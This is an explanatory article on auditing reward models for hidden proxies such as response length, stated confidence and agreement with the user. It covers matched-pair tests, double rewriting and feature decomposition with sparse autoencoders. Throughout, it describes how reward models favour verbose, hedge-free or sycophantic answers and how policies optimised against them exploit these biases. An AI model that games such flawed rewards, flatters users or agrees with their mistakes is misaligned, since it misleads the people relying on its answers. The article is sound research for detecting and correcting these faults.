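# Finding hidden proxy variables in reward models with feature decomposition

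## Reward models and the proxies they learn

A reward model is a language model that reads a prompt and a response and returns a single score instead of text. A higher score should mean that people would judge the response better. Developers use these scores in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a set of methods for shaping how a chatbot behaves after its initial training on large amounts of text. The chatbot being trained, usually called the policy, produces far more responses than people could grade, so the reward model grades them.

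A reward model can rank most responses correctly even if its scores depend partly on a proxy for quality, such as a response's length, confident tone or agreement with the user. Training against those scores will then produce longer, more confident or more agreeable responses, whether or not they are better. Feature decomposition looks for such proxies inside the model. It splits the score into parts called features, and an auditor then checks whether any feature both correlates with the suspect attribute and affects the score.

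### Learning a score from pairs

The training data are pairs: one prompt, two responses, and a label for the response that a human rater or another AI model chose. The standard recipe, which Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, derives step by step, goes back to a 1952 model of paired comparisons by Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry. It turns the gap between two scores into a probability:

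$$P(\text{chosen beats rejected}) = \sigma(r_c - r_r), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}$$

Training minimises the Bradley-Terry loss, $-\log \sigma(r_c - r_r)$, averaged over all pairs, where $r_c$ is the score of the chosen response and $r_r$ is the score of the rejected one.

Suppose the chosen response scores 1.5 and the rejected one 0.5. The gap is 1, so the model gives the rater's choice a probability of 0.73, and the loss is 0.31. With the two scores swapped, the probability is 0.27 and the loss is 1.31. The loss is also steeper there, with a slope of 0.73 instead of 0.27, so pairs that the model ranks wrongly affect its weights more.

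Adding 10 to both scores leaves the gap at 1 and the loss at 0.31. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025) point out in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* that adding any quantity that depends only on the prompt leaves the fit to the data unchanged. The preference data therefore determine only the differences in score between responses to the same prompt, so a score of 4 on a cooking question and 2 on a legal question doesn't show that the cooking answer is better.

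If coding prompts tend to get both high scores and long answers, pooling all prompts will show a correlation between score and length that has nothing to do with how the reward model ranks responses to the same prompt. An auditor can avoid this by comparing responses within a prompt, or by first subtracting each prompt's average score, as Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, do in their experiments.

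The best level of an attribute can also depend on the prompt. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar give the example of conciseness, which should be higher in a summary than in a piece of creative writing. Length can be part of what makes a response good on one kind of prompt and padding on another, so an auditor cannot assume that a reward model's dependence on length is always a fault.

### Reinforcement learning and best-of-N selection

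In reinforcement learning the policy writes responses, the reward model scores them, and an update makes high-scoring responses more likely. Developers usually add a penalty that keeps the policy close to where it started:

$$\text{maximise} \quad \mathbb{E}[r(x,y)] - \frac{1}{\beta}\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{base}})$$

The KL term measures how far the policy $\pi$ has moved from the base policy $\pi_{\text{base}}$, and a larger $\beta$ means stronger optimisation. In the ideal case, optimisation multiplies each response's original probability by $e^{\beta r}$ and then rescales the results. If two responses were equally likely at the start and their scores differ by 1, the higher-scoring one becomes 2.7 times as likely as the other at $\beta = 1$ and 20 times as likely at $\beta = 3$.

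Best-of-N selection needs no training. The policy generates N responses to a prompt, and the system returns the one with the highest score. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) also lists filtering training data and automated red-teaming (a machine search for prompts that make a model misbehave) as uses of reward models, so a flaw in one reward model can affect several applications.

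The same formula determines how optimisation changes the frequency of a behaviour such as agreeing with the user's mistake. Shapira and colleagues prove that under weak optimisation, the frequency changes by roughly $\beta$ times the covariance between the behaviour and the score, taken over the base policy's responses. Best-of-N obeys a similar rule, with a power of the response's reward rank in place of the score. If the base policy's agreeable responses score slightly higher on average, that is enough for a little optimisation to make them more common. Under strong optimisation, the few highest-scoring responses dominate, and the behaviour can change in the opposite direction to the one the averages suggest.

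### Why training finds the shortcut

In the preference data, longer responses win somewhat more often than shorter ones. *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023) measured how often choosing the longer response matches the preference label. The two matched for 55.7% of pairs in WebGPT (long answers to open questions, with human labels), 59.6% in a set of technical answers from Stack Exchange ranked by upvotes, and 63.1% in RLCD, a set of machine-made dialogues. *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* (2024) analyzed 14 common preference datasets and found the same tendency.

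A simple reward model might score responses only by adding a bonus $w$ to the longer one. If the longer response wins 60% of the time, the loss is lowest at $w = \log(0.6/0.4) = 0.41$. The average loss then falls from 0.693, the value for giving each response a 50% chance of winning, to 0.673. This gain is small but very easy to get. The calculation doesn't include the raters' reasons for their choices. The labels, and therefore $w$, would be the same whether the raters valued thoroughness, which takes words, liked length for its own sake, or skimmed and chose whichever response looked like more work.

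A reward model that measured thoroughness perfectly would not need a length bonus, provided length carried no further information. Real reward models are far less accurate, and length is much easier to learn than quality. Singhal and colleagues tracked the score gap between the two responses in each training pair over several passes through the data. The gap stayed near zero on most pairs. The confident predictions, including the confidently wrong ones, followed the rule of preferring the longer response. Among responses to the same prompt, the finished reward models' scores correlated with length at 0.72 on WebGPT, 0.55 on Stack Exchange and 0.67 on RLCD, much more strongly than the mild length imbalance in the labels would suggest.

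Balancing the data only partly helps. When Singhal and colleagues removed pairs until longer and shorter responses won equally often, the correlation between length and reward on WebGPT dropped to about zero (−0.13), but the model's accuracy also fell from 61.5% to 52.6%, barely better than chance. On RLCD the correlation hardly changed, staying at 0.62. *Patterning in Practice* (Wang, Donoway and Murfet, 2026) attributes the defect to the training data and the learning process jointly, and the RLCD result fits that explanation better than one based on label counts alone.

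Reward models learn other surface cues in the same way. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) examined 2,500 response pairs from the Skywork collection, which developers have used to train many of the leading open reward models. When only one response in a pair used list-style formatting, it won 65.5% of the time. The figure for jargon was 54.4%.

Shapira and colleagues show that only comparisons between an agreeing response and a correcting one can create a gap in reward between the two kinds of response. When the model can fit the preferences exactly, the gap has the same sign as the average log-odds that raters prefer agreement in those comparisons. Suppose raters prefer the agreeing response 55 to 45 on nine such pairs out of ten, and the correcting response 95 to 5 on the tenth. The average log-odds are about −0.11, so the learned reward favours correction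 on average even though agreement won nine of the ten comparisons. Counting wins is therefore only a rough guide to what the reward model will learn. Shapira and colleagues suggest that raters may lean towards agreement because a supportive answer feels better or because they share the user's mistake.

Ordinary validation will usually miss these proxies. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar built preference labels from two rated qualities, truthfulness (weight ¼) and instruction-following (weight ¾), and varied how strongly the two were correlated in the training set. As the correlation rose from 0 to 0.9, accuracy on new pairs of the same kind fell from 69.3% to 67.6%, a drop few developers would notice. On pairs where the correlation ran the other way, accuracy fell from 64.5% to 57.8%. At a correlation of 0.6, close to the 0.63 in the full dataset they drew on, the two accuracies had already fallen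 to 67.8% and 59.7%.

### Two senses of "proxy"

Researchers use "proxy" for two things. Sometimes the proxy is the whole reward, which stands in for a judgement that people don't have time to make. Lambert calls reward models "proxy objectives", and *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (Zhang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) describes them as proxies for human preferences.

The other usage comes from research on discrimination, where a proxy is a variable inside a decision system that stands in for something else. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025) describes a bank whose model predicts loan defaults from past data. The data do not record skin colour, but the model learns that people from a certain postal code often default, and postal code can correlate with skin colour. The article quotes Barocas and Selbst, who use the term "redundant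 encodings" for such cases, where other data encode the attribute even though no column records it directly.

*What is Proxy Discrimination?* (2022) distinguishes the claim that zip code is a proxy for race, which describes an association, from the claim that a credit model uses zip code as a proxy for race, which describes how the model works. Correlated variables are common, and most do no harm. *Proxy Non-Discrimination in Data-Driven Systems* (2017) gives the example of a bank in a town where zip code predicts race. The bank approves applicants from a set of zip codes that is unrelated to race, so its rule does not use the association. Another bank might first compute something from the zip codes that does predict race, and base its decisions on that. It is difficult to distinguish the two banks using only their inputs and decisions, so the paper examines the program's internal steps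 to find the intermediate computation.

Feature decomposition looks for proxies inside the reward model. In the audit, length is called the suspect attribute, and the proxy is whatever quantity inside the model stands in for length and feeds into the score. This differs from the common usage, in which length itself is called a proxy for quality.

### Activations, the reward head and sparse autoencoders

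Finding a hidden proxy in a reward model requires knowing how the model computes its score. A language model breaks text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. At every layer, each token has a list of numbers, often several thousand, called activations. In a typical reward model, the last layer's activations at the final token go into the reward head, which multiplies each activation by a fixed weight and adds up the results to get the score. With three activations of 2, −1 and 0.5 and weights of 0.3, 0.4 and −0.2, the score would be 0.6 − 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.1.

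The last step of the calculation is therefore a sum, and one can see what every activation contributed. But a single activation rarely corresponds to anything a person could name. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second, smaller network that rewrites the activations in more readable terms. It represents each set of activations with only a few features from a large learned dictionary, and it is trained to reconstruct the original numbers from those features as closely as it can. Zhang and colleagues used a dictionary 16 times as large as the list of activations. For a list of 4,096 numbers, that makes 65,536 features, of which at most 192 are active at once.

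Zhang and colleagues then trained a reward model whose head takes these features as input, so the score is exactly a weighted sum of them. One feature responds to calculations and programming, another to ethical considerations such as privacy. GPT-4o wrote these labels by summarising the texts that activate each feature, and they are best treated as hypotheses. An SAE can also decompose the activations of an existing reward model, but it doesn't reconstruct them exactly, and part of the score depends on the reconstruction error.

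### How a proxy stays hidden

A reward model reads tokens and has no separate input for length. The length of a response is implicit in its tokens, much as race was implicit in the postal codes. Confidence and agreement are implicit too, and they are harder to measure, even for a human reader. Because none of these is a separate input, developers can't remove one by deleting a column, the obvious first remedy in the bank's case.

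The signal may also be spread across many features. Suppose 100 equally weighted features each share just 1% of their variance with length and are otherwise unrelated. An auditor who inspects them one at a time will see nothing worth reporting, but their sum shares about half its variance with length.

Two signals may also cancel each other out. Suppose one part of the reward adds 0.5 for every extra 100 words and another subtracts 0.5 for every extra paragraph. If every paragraph in the test responses is about 100 words long, a plot of score against length is flat, and a test that uses only inputs and scores would find no problem. A policy that writes one very long paragraph would then get the length bonus without the paragraph penalty.

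### The steps of an audit

An auditor first names the suspect attributes, decides how to measure each one, and tests the reward model from outside on a fixed set of prompts and responses, called the audit distribution. The auditor then splits the reward into features and searches for a component, meaning a weighted group of features, that is strongly associated with an attribute and has a large influence on the score. Ablating the flagged features, by setting them to zero or a constant, shows whether the score depends on them. The auditor then judges whether this dependence is legitimate, because no calculation can settle that. If the dependence is not legitimate, the auditor repairs the model and repeats the checks, this time including responses from a policy optimised against the repaired score.

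## What outside tests have found about length, confidence and agreement

In an outside test, the auditor gives the reward model prompts and responses and looks only at the scores. This requires no access to activations, so it is the easiest way to start an audit, and the results help the auditor decide which attributes to look for inside the model. Before running a test, the auditor has to decide how to measure each suspect attribute, how to build pairs of responses that differ mainly in that attribute, and how an unbiased reward model would score those pairs.

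Some attributes can be measured by counting. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) measures length in characters and counts paragraph breaks, exclamation marks and the double asterisks that produce bold text. For confidence and agreement, an auditor can ask people or another language model to rate each response, or can deliberately add the attribute to the text.

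Deliberately adding an attribute to a response creates a matched pair, two responses to the same prompt that differ only in that attribute. Any difference in their scores is then due to the attribute. Comparing ordinary responses doesn't isolate the attribute in this way, because long answers also tend to contain more information and confident answers are more often right.

Fein and colleagues ran matched-pair tests for all three attributes on five open reward models. Three are from the Skywork-Reward-V2 series and are built on the language models Llama 8B, Qwen 8B and Qwen 0.6B (sizes are in billions of parameters). The fourth, from the Allen Institute for AI, also uses Llama 8B. The fifth is an older OpenAssistant model that uses DeBERTa, a smaller and earlier kind of language model. When they wrote the paper, Skywork-Llama-8B ranked first on RewardBench 2, a standard test of how accurately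 reward models rank responses.

### Length

Early work on length looked at correlations and at how policies changed during training. Singhal and colleagues trained policies against the length-correlated reward models described earlier. The average response grew from 100 to 230 tokens on WebGPT, from 203 to 257 on Stack Exchange and from 59 to 94 on RLCD. To measure how much of the rise in score came from length, they sorted responses from before and after training into bins 20 tokens wide and compared scores within each bin. The gain within bins was 2% of the total gain on WebGPT, 53% on Stack Exchange and 27% on RLCD.

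Singhal and colleagues then replaced the reward model with a formula that rewarded only closeness to a target length. Simulated judges preferred the resulting policy to the starting one 56% of the time on WebGPT and 64% on RLCD, compared with 58% and 63% with the real reward models. The judges were language models, which Singhal and colleagues acknowledge may favour long answers themselves. The experiment therefore shows that a popular measure of success could barely distinguish the real reward models from a length target, but not that those models had learned only length.

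Fein and colleagues tested length directly, using grade-school maths problems from the GSM8K dataset because a maths solution can be correct whether it is short or long. They had a Llama model attempt each problem 100 times and kept one correct and one incorrect solution, which averaged 171 and 184 words. The same model then expanded the correct solution to an average of 477 words. They compared how often the reward model scored the correct solution above the incorrect one when the correct solution was concise and when it was verbose. An unbiased reward model should do equally well in both cases.

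Fein and colleagues ask only that extra words not make a wrong answer beat a right one. A reward model could still reasonably score a 477-word solution to a simple problem below a 171-word one. *BiasReducer* (2026) separates length bias, a preference for longer or shorter responses regardless of quality, from verbosity bias, a preference for needless detail or repetition.

| Reward model | Concise correct answer beats incorrect | Verbose correct answer beats incorrect | Score–length correlation within prompts | Score–length correlation, prompts pooled |
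|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5% | 83.7% | 0.17 | 0.61 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% | 0.09 | 0.47 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% | 71.0% | 0.07 | 0.30 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% | 56.2% | −0.06 | 0.37 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2% | 67.7% | 0.13 | 0.27 |

DeBERTa has the classic bias toward long answers. It can't distinguish a correct solution from an incorrect one of similar length, but it looks accurate when the correct one is much longer. The four newer models are biased against long answers, and AllenAI-Llama-8B loses 25 points of accuracy when the correct solution is verbose. Fein and colleagues attribute this to developers curating the training data to remove the preference for long answers, a correction that seems to have gone too far.

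An auditor relying on the two right-hand columns would have reached a different conclusion. The within-prompt figures compare 64 responses to each of 512 general instructions from AlpacaEval, and the pooled figures come from RewardBench 2. Every pooled correlation is positive, including those of the four models that give verbose solutions lower scores. The different datasets don't fully explain the gap between pooled and within-prompt figures, because on the AlpacaEval responses alone, the average size of the correlation was 0.32 with prompts pooled and 0.10 within prompts. An auditor who relied on the pooled figure would report that AllenAI-Llama-8B prefers long answers and might add a length penalty, which would make the model's real fault worse.

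Fein and colleagues' design includes no verbose incorrect solution, so it can't show whether extra words lower the scores of wrong answers as much as those of right ones. A small model told to triple the length of a solution may also introduce a mistake or repeat itself, which a reward model should penalize.

Neutrality is not always the right target either. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) collects published evidence on this, including a study of two ways of suppressing length bias. Both methods reduced the correlation between score and length, but they also lowered overall accuracy and more than doubled the failure rate on prompts where annotators preferred the longer response.

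### Expressed confidence

Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, isolated the effect of stated confidence on reward models. They took response pairs from the original RewardBench, told the reward model in the prompt that answers would carry a confidence score from 0 to 10, and appended a line with a score to each response. High scores were random numbers from 7 to 10, and low scores were random numbers from 0 to 3. They compared the high- and low-confidence versions of the same response, so only the stated confidence differed. An unbiased reward model should prefer the high-confidence version of a good response and the low-confidence version of a bad one.

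The two models that Leng and colleagues feature met only the first requirement. ArmoRM, a reward model built on Llama 8B, and Tulu-2-DPO-7B, a chat model whose training method allows it to serve as a reward model, both favoured high confidence on good and bad responses alike. When the researchers put the low confidence score on the better response and the high score on the worse one, both models picked the worse response much more often than before. Policies trained with reinforcement learning also mostly gave scores near the top of the scale when asked to rate their own answers to a set of common-sense questions. Before that training, the same models had given a wider spread of scores.

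A line stating a confidence score is unusual text, though, and Leng and colleagues note that reward models' training data generally lack such lines. The test may partly measure how a reward model handles something it has rarely seen. Fein and colleagues used ordinary hedging instead. One version of an answer begins "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" and the other states the answer outright. With C for a correct answer, I for an incorrect one and U for added uncertainty, a reward model that is competent at the task should produce this ordering:

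$$r(C) \ge r(C+U) \ge r(I+U) \ge r(I)$$

A direct correct answer is the most useful. A hedged correct answer is less useful but should still rank above any incorrect one. Among incorrect answers, a hedged one is better because the reader can see that it may be wrong.

All five models broke the ordering on four sets of multiple-choice questions covering maths, general knowledge and reasoning. Their accuracy at choosing a correct answer over a direct incorrect one fell by an average of 22.6 percentage points when the correct answer was hedged. The drop ranged from 9.4 points for DeBERTa to 30.6 for Skywork-Qwen-0.6B. On the maths questions, the leaderboard-topping Skywork-Llama-8B scored the hedged correct answer above the direct incorrect one only 26.5% of the time.

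The reward models did worst on the last step of the ordering, which places a hedged wrong answer above the same wrong answer stated directly. Skywork-Llama-8B scored the hedged version higher in 0.7% of the maths cases. The hedged version scored higher more than half the time in only one of the 20 combinations of model and dataset, AllenAI-Llama-8B on PlausibleQA.

Ideally, a reward model would not penalise hedging on questions it can't answer. AllenAI-Llama-8B came close to this on PlausibleQA. It scored the direct version of the correct answer above the hedged one 84.6% of the time where it had ranked the plain answers correctly, but only 23.5% of the time where it had ranked them wrongly. This result was the exception. On the maths questions, Skywork-Llama-8B scored the direct version higher in 100% of cases, whether or not it had ranked the plain answers correctly.

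Fein and colleagues also repeated Leng and colleagues' test with the words "low", "medium" and "high", because some models favoured particular numbers on a scale. They correlated the confidence label that a reward model scored highest with whether the model had identified the correct answer. The correlation was 0.35 for Skywork-Llama-8B and close to zero for DeBERTa, with the others in between. In the better models, then, the top-scoring label partly tracks whether the model was right, which a count of how often "high" wins would not show. The bias that Leng and colleagues found in 2024 is still present in much more accurate reward models.

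The hedging pair is close to ideal because the wording is fixed and no language model rewrites anything. But the hedge also adds seven words and a first-person voice. Comparing it with a neutral opening of the same length would show how much of the drop comes from doubt.

### Agreement with the user

Agreement is the hardest of the three to measure because it depends on the prompt as well as the response. The same sentence can match one user's view and contradict another's, and agreeing is a fault only when the user is wrong. Excessive agreement is usually called sycophancy.

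In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 compare the two responses in each of 15,000 human-labelled preference pairs on 23 features, such as which response was more truthful, more empathetic or closer to the user's beliefs. They then fitted a weighted sum of these comparisons to the human choices. This tiny reward model, with 23 readable inputs, predicted new choices with 71.3% accuracy, compared with about 72% for a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data.

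Matching the user's beliefs was consistently one of the most predictive features, though not always the top one, and no single feature changed a response's chance of being preferred by more than about 6 percentage points. Truthfulness also made human raters in this dataset more likely to prefer a response, so whether a reward model trained on their choices favours a false but agreeable answer depends on how much weight it gives to agreement and truthfulness.

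Sharma and colleagues next tested the reward model that Anthropic had used to train Claude 2. As they selected responses more strongly by its score, some forms of sycophancy increased and others decreased. For comparison, they also scored responses with the same model after adding a dialogue to its prompt in which the user explicitly asks for truthful answers. Selecting by these scores gave more truthful responses, so the model could evidently distinguish truthful responses better than its ordinary scores suggested.

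Later work has narrowed the claim about the data. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) graded agreement in three preference datasets, accounting for whether the user's claim was valid. Preferred responses were somewhat more validating on average, but ties were common, and the largest margins often occurred where agreement was appropriate. An audit that counts agreement without checking whether the user is right will therefore flag many sound judgements as bias.

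Fein and colleagues avoid this problem by using questions with known answers. They keep only the questions on which the reward model scores the correct option highest. They then add a sentence to the user's message that suggests an answer, and check which option now scores highest. If the suggestion is wrong, an unbiased reward model should still score the correct option highest, because it did so without the suggestion.

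All five models followed wrong suggestions: Skywork-Qwen-8B in 24% of cases, Skywork-Llama-8B in 31%, Skywork-Qwen-0.6B in 43%, AllenAI-Llama-8B in 58% and DeBERTa in 63%. The rate also varied by subject. Skywork-Llama-8B followed the user's mistake on 51% of the maths questions and 12% of those in PlausibleQA, so an auditor who tested only one subject could badly misjudge the overall rate.

On the same kind of filtered questions, when the user suggested the right answer, AllenAI-Llama-8B chose it 99.6% of the time and Skywork-Qwen-8B 95.9%. DeBERTa chose it only 60.2% of the time, although it had answered all of these questions correctly without a suggestion. Agreement with the user can't explain why it switched away from a right answer the user had suggested. Apparently any extra sentence in the prompt can change its choice, and some of its 63% on wrong suggestions may come from the same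 instability. A control sentence that suggests no answer would separate this instability from agreement.

### Which model wrote the response

Reward models can also respond to the writing style of particular language models. Fein and colleagues measured this with ten open language models. They calculated how probable each response was under one of the ten and subtracted the median for the other nine. A high value means the response resembles that model's writing more than the others'. They correlated these values with reward scores over 4,800 responses.

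The correlations were weak, with an average size between 0.08 and 0.12 depending on the reward model, though some were larger. Text resembling Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's tended to score higher in all five reward models (0.18 to 0.37), while Skywork-Llama-8B tended to give lower scores to text resembling a 7B Llama 2 chat model's (−0.21). Squaring a correlation gives roughly the share of variation in score ranks that it accounts for, so a correlation of 0.1 accounts for about 1% and one of 0.37 for about 14%.

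Fein and colleagues treat this as contamination of the reward. The evidence is weaker than for hedging, because these are not matched pairs. Qwen2.5 is newer and stronger than Llama 2, and text that resembles its output may simply be better. *CHARM* (2025) partly addresses this problem by using human votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where people choose between responses from different models. It compares how often a reward model scores one language model's responses above another's with the win rate implied by those votes. If a reward model favours one language model much more than the voters do, quality as people judge it doesn't explain that bias.

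Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026), in *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, trace the problem to the training data. They trained the same small reward model on 25 different subsets of a preference dataset, with each pair included in 20 subsets and left out of 5. They measured how far the model memorised a pair by comparing how well it ranked that pair when it had and hadn't trained on it. They then used a simpler model to predict these results from 84 features of the responses and information about the users and the source of each response.

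In PRISM, a dataset with responses from 21 language models, the best predictor was which model had written each response. The reward models had learned that people tend to like certain models' writing. On new pairs, they did much worse when people had rejected a favoured model's response, and they ranked such pairs correctly mainly when they had memorised them. The cue Verhoeven and colleagues identified is the individual model, not the company that made it.

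Another dataset, Community Alignment, offers no such cue, because a single model wrote all its responses. On this dataset, the reward models did worse on new pairs from less educated users. This group hardly differed from the others in English proficiency or choice of topics, but almost all of it came from a second round of recruitment, a variable that an auditor would be unlikely to list as a possible proxy.

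Verhoeven and colleagues also found the older length bias. On new pairs, their reward models scored longer and more complex responses higher even where people had chosen the shorter one. They trained these models on the human choices without the curation used for the Skywork models, which suggests that the preference for length returns when nobody corrects for it. Their three features for sycophancy contributed little. The main experiments used models with 1 billion parameters, and a smaller run with 3-billion-parameter models gave similar results. The paper acknowledges that these are associations and don't establish what causes the scores.

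### Rewriting twice

When an auditor can't add an attribute with a fixed phrase, the usual method is to have a language model rewrite the response, but the rewrite can also change other things. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) demonstrate this in *RATE* with an attribute that shouldn't matter, whether a film review starts with a vowel. They added typos to the reviews that did, then asked GPT-4o to rewrite each one so that it no longer started with a vowel and to change nothing else. GPT-4o also fixed the typos.

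One review with typos scored −7.6. Its rewrite, without the initial vowel or the typos, scored −5.6. Comparing the two suggests that starting with a vowel costs 2 points. Reber and colleagues' remedy is to rewrite the rewrite, restoring the vowel. This third version also scored −5.6, and since neither rewritten version has typos, the comparison between them gives the right answer, zero. For a response $y$ that has the attribute, with $\mathrm{Re}(y,0)$ for a rewrite that removes it and $\mathrm{Re}(y,1)$ for one that adds it, the two estimates are:

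$$\text{single rewrite:}\quad R(y) - R(\mathrm{Re}(y,0))$$

$$\text{double rewrite:}\quad R(\mathrm{Re}(\mathrm{Re}(y,0),1)) - R(\mathrm{Re}(y,0))$$

Averaging over many responses gives the effect of the attribute. As Reber and colleagues added more typos, the single-rewrite estimate moved further from zero, and so did the difference in average score between reviews with and without the initial vowel. The double-rewrite estimate stayed near zero. Rewriting 25,000 reviews twice cost about $60.

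On several leading reward models of the time, the double rewrite found a much smaller effect of length than the comparison of averages did. Reber and colleagues conclude that reported length bias may be mainly an artefact of naive evaluation. They also re-examined a reward model designed to correct biases in an earlier one, including length bias. The improvement on length was smaller than it had appeared, and the new model may have started to penalise complexity.

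The proof that the method works assumes that the accidental changes don't depend on the direction of the rewrite, and that their effect on the score simply adds to the effect of the attribute. Typos fit these assumptions well, because GPT-4o corrects them in either direction. Length probably violates the first assumption, because a model that shortens an answer has to drop some content, and when it lengthens the result again it has to invent replacements. Reber and colleagues' estimates for length are better than a raw comparison, but they don't show conclusively how much of the bias is real.

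In their length test, Fein and colleagues rewrote each solution once to make it verbose. Rewriting the verbose solutions back to their original length would show whether the lost accuracy returns.

*BiasReducer* draws on 140,000 human comparisons from Chatbot Arena, without rewriting the responses. It selects cases where people clearly preferred one response even though the other was longer or more heavily formatted. Real pairs differ in many ways, so they can't isolate the cause of a wrong choice, but they contain the kind of text that people and models actually produce.

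### Unnamed suspects and net effects

A matched pair can only test an attribute that someone has thought of. In *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) make the same objection to repair methods that need a list of unwanted attributes, because it is hard to anticipate every pattern a policy might exploit. One attribute that is easy to miss is the order of the options in a question, which Fein and colleagues believe they were the first to test in reward models. Skywork-Llama-8B's accuracy on maths questions changed by 24 points depending on whether the prompt listed the correct option first or last. Researchers have begun to automate the search for biases that nobody has named.

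Scores also show only the net effect of everything inside the model, so opposing effects can cancel, like the length bonus and paragraph penalty described earlier. Equal scores for a matched pair are therefore weak evidence that the model ignores the attribute.

A clear gap in scores can have more than one explanation. Suppose a reward model gives its highest score to a wrong answer that the user suggested. The model may contain a feature that detects agreement and raises the score. Or the suggestion may have changed the model's estimate of which answer is correct, with no bonus for agreement. Deleting an agreement feature would help in the first case and do nothing in the second. An auditor can't tell from the scores alone which case applies.

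## What counts as a proxy: association plus influence

An auditor looking inside a reward model needs a rule for deciding which parts count as a proxy. The rule used in this audit comes from privacy research. *Use Privacy in Data-Driven Systems* (Datta, Fredrikson and colleagues, 2017) starts from the case of Target, a department store criticized in 2012 for inferring from shopping histories which customers were pregnant and marketing baby products to them. A company could do much the same without recording a prediction of pregnancy, if the model that chooses the advertisements computes something equivalent as an intermediate step.

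Under this definition, a step inside the model counts as a proxy if its result is strongly associated with the protected attribute and changing that result changes the model's output. In a reward model, the attribute could be length, confidence or agreement with the user, and the output is the score.

### The definition

Datta and colleagues treat the model as a program $p$ and split it into two parts. The first, $p_1$, computes an intermediate result $U$ from the inputs, and the second, $p_2$, computes the output from the inputs and $U$. Substituting $p_1$ for $U$ in $p_2$ must give the original program. Most programs can be split this way in many places, and a program has proxy use if at least one split meets both conditions.

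They measure association by normalised mutual information:

$$d(U,Z) = 1 - \frac{H(U \mid Z) + H(Z \mid U)}{H(U,Z)}$$

$Z$ is the protected attribute and $H$ is entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. $H(U,Z)$ is the uncertainty about both values together, $H(U \mid Z)$ is the uncertainty that remains about $U$ once $Z$ is known, and $H(Z \mid U)$ is the uncertainty that remains about $Z$ once $U$ is known. $d$ is 1 if each value determines the other, since nothing then remains uncertain, and 0 if the two are independent. Relabelling the values doesn't change $d$, so a step that outputs 1 for short responses and 0 for long ones is as good a proxy for length as one that does the opposite.

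The formula for influence compares two runs of the program:

$$\iota(p_1,p_2) = \mathbb{E}_{x,x'} \Pr\left[\, p_2(x,\, p_1(x)) \neq p_2(x,\, p_1(x')) \,\right]$$

The cases $x$ and $x'$ are independent random draws from the population. One run uses $x$ as usual, and the other replaces only its intermediate result with the one from $x'$. Influence is the share of these swaps that change the output. Proxy use means that some split has an association of at least $\epsilon$ and an influence of at least $\delta$, where the auditor chooses both thresholds.

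Datta and colleagues tried this on a decision tree trained on a 1987 survey of Indonesian women to predict what kind of contraception, if any, each woman used. The tree had no access to the women's religion. Their search flagged a step that predicted no contraception for women under 31 with below-average education and fewer than four children. The education condition alone was even more closely associated with religion than the full step was, and almost as influential. An auditor using the search therefore learns which part of the model to examine, as well as whether the model contains a proxy.

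### Four versions of a retailer

Datta and colleagues explain the definition using the example of a retailer that advertises baby products. Purchases of products a1 and a2, such as prenatal vitamins and scent-free lotion, suggest that a customer is pregnant, while purchases of n1 and n2, such as alcohol and camping gear, suggest that she isn't. Customers with low "retail engagement" don't look at advertisements, and engagement is unrelated to pregnancy.

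Suppose half the customers are pregnant and each customer has bought exactly one product. Pregnant customers have bought a1 or a2, the others have bought n1 or n2, and all four products are equally common. Half of each group has high engagement.

| Version | Who gets the advertisement | Share of pregnant customers | Share of other customers | Association of the intermediate result with pregnancy | Influence |
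|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit use | Customers whose pharmacy data show a pregnancy | 100% | 0% | 1 | 0.5 |
| Inferred use | Buyers of a1 or a2 | 100% | 0% | 1 | 0.5 |
| No use | Buyers of a1 or n1 | 50% | 50% | 0 | 0.5 |
| Masked use | Buyers of a1 or a2 with high engagement, buyers of n1 or n2 with low engagement | 50% | 50% | 1 | 0.5 |

In the masked version, the intermediate result is whether the customer bought a1 or a2. It predicts pregnancy perfectly, and changing it always reverses the decision. Its influence is 0.5 in every row because redrawing a fifty-fifty result changes it half the time.

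An auditor who only compared how often each group gets the advertisement would catch explicit and inferred use but couldn't tell masked use from no use. The masked retailer sends baby advertisements to customers who aren't pregnant, but only to those who won't look at them. To hide the association completely, it also has to skip the pregnant customers who wouldn't look. Otherwise, 100% of pregnant customers and 50% of the others would get the advertisement.

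The mask hides the pattern only from a test that pools all customers. Among those with high engagement, every pregnant customer gets the advertisement and nobody else does, so an auditor who split the data by engagement would find the pattern without examining the model's internals. But the auditor would have to know which variable to split by. A retailer's data has a short list of columns to try, but a reward model's input is free text, which has no such list.

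The "no use" retailer would also have proxy use with thresholds of 0.2 for association and 0.3 for influence. Its rule contains a smaller step that checks whether the customer bought a1, and that step has an association with pregnancy of 0.21 and an influence of 0.31.

### Why association has to run in both directions

Association depends on how well the record and the attribute predict each other. A customer's full purchase record reveals whether she is pregnant, but pregnancy doesn't reveal the record, because a pregnant customer may have bought either a1 or a2. This lowers the record's association to 0.5 in the example above. With 1,024 equally likely records instead of four, it would be 0.1. If predicting the attribute were enough to make the record a proxy, every retailer that used the record would fail the test, including the one that makes no use of pregnancy status.

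The same problem would be worse for reward models. The text of a response determines its length, and every reward model takes the text as input, so every reward model would have a proxy for length under a one-directional test, regardless of how it used the text.

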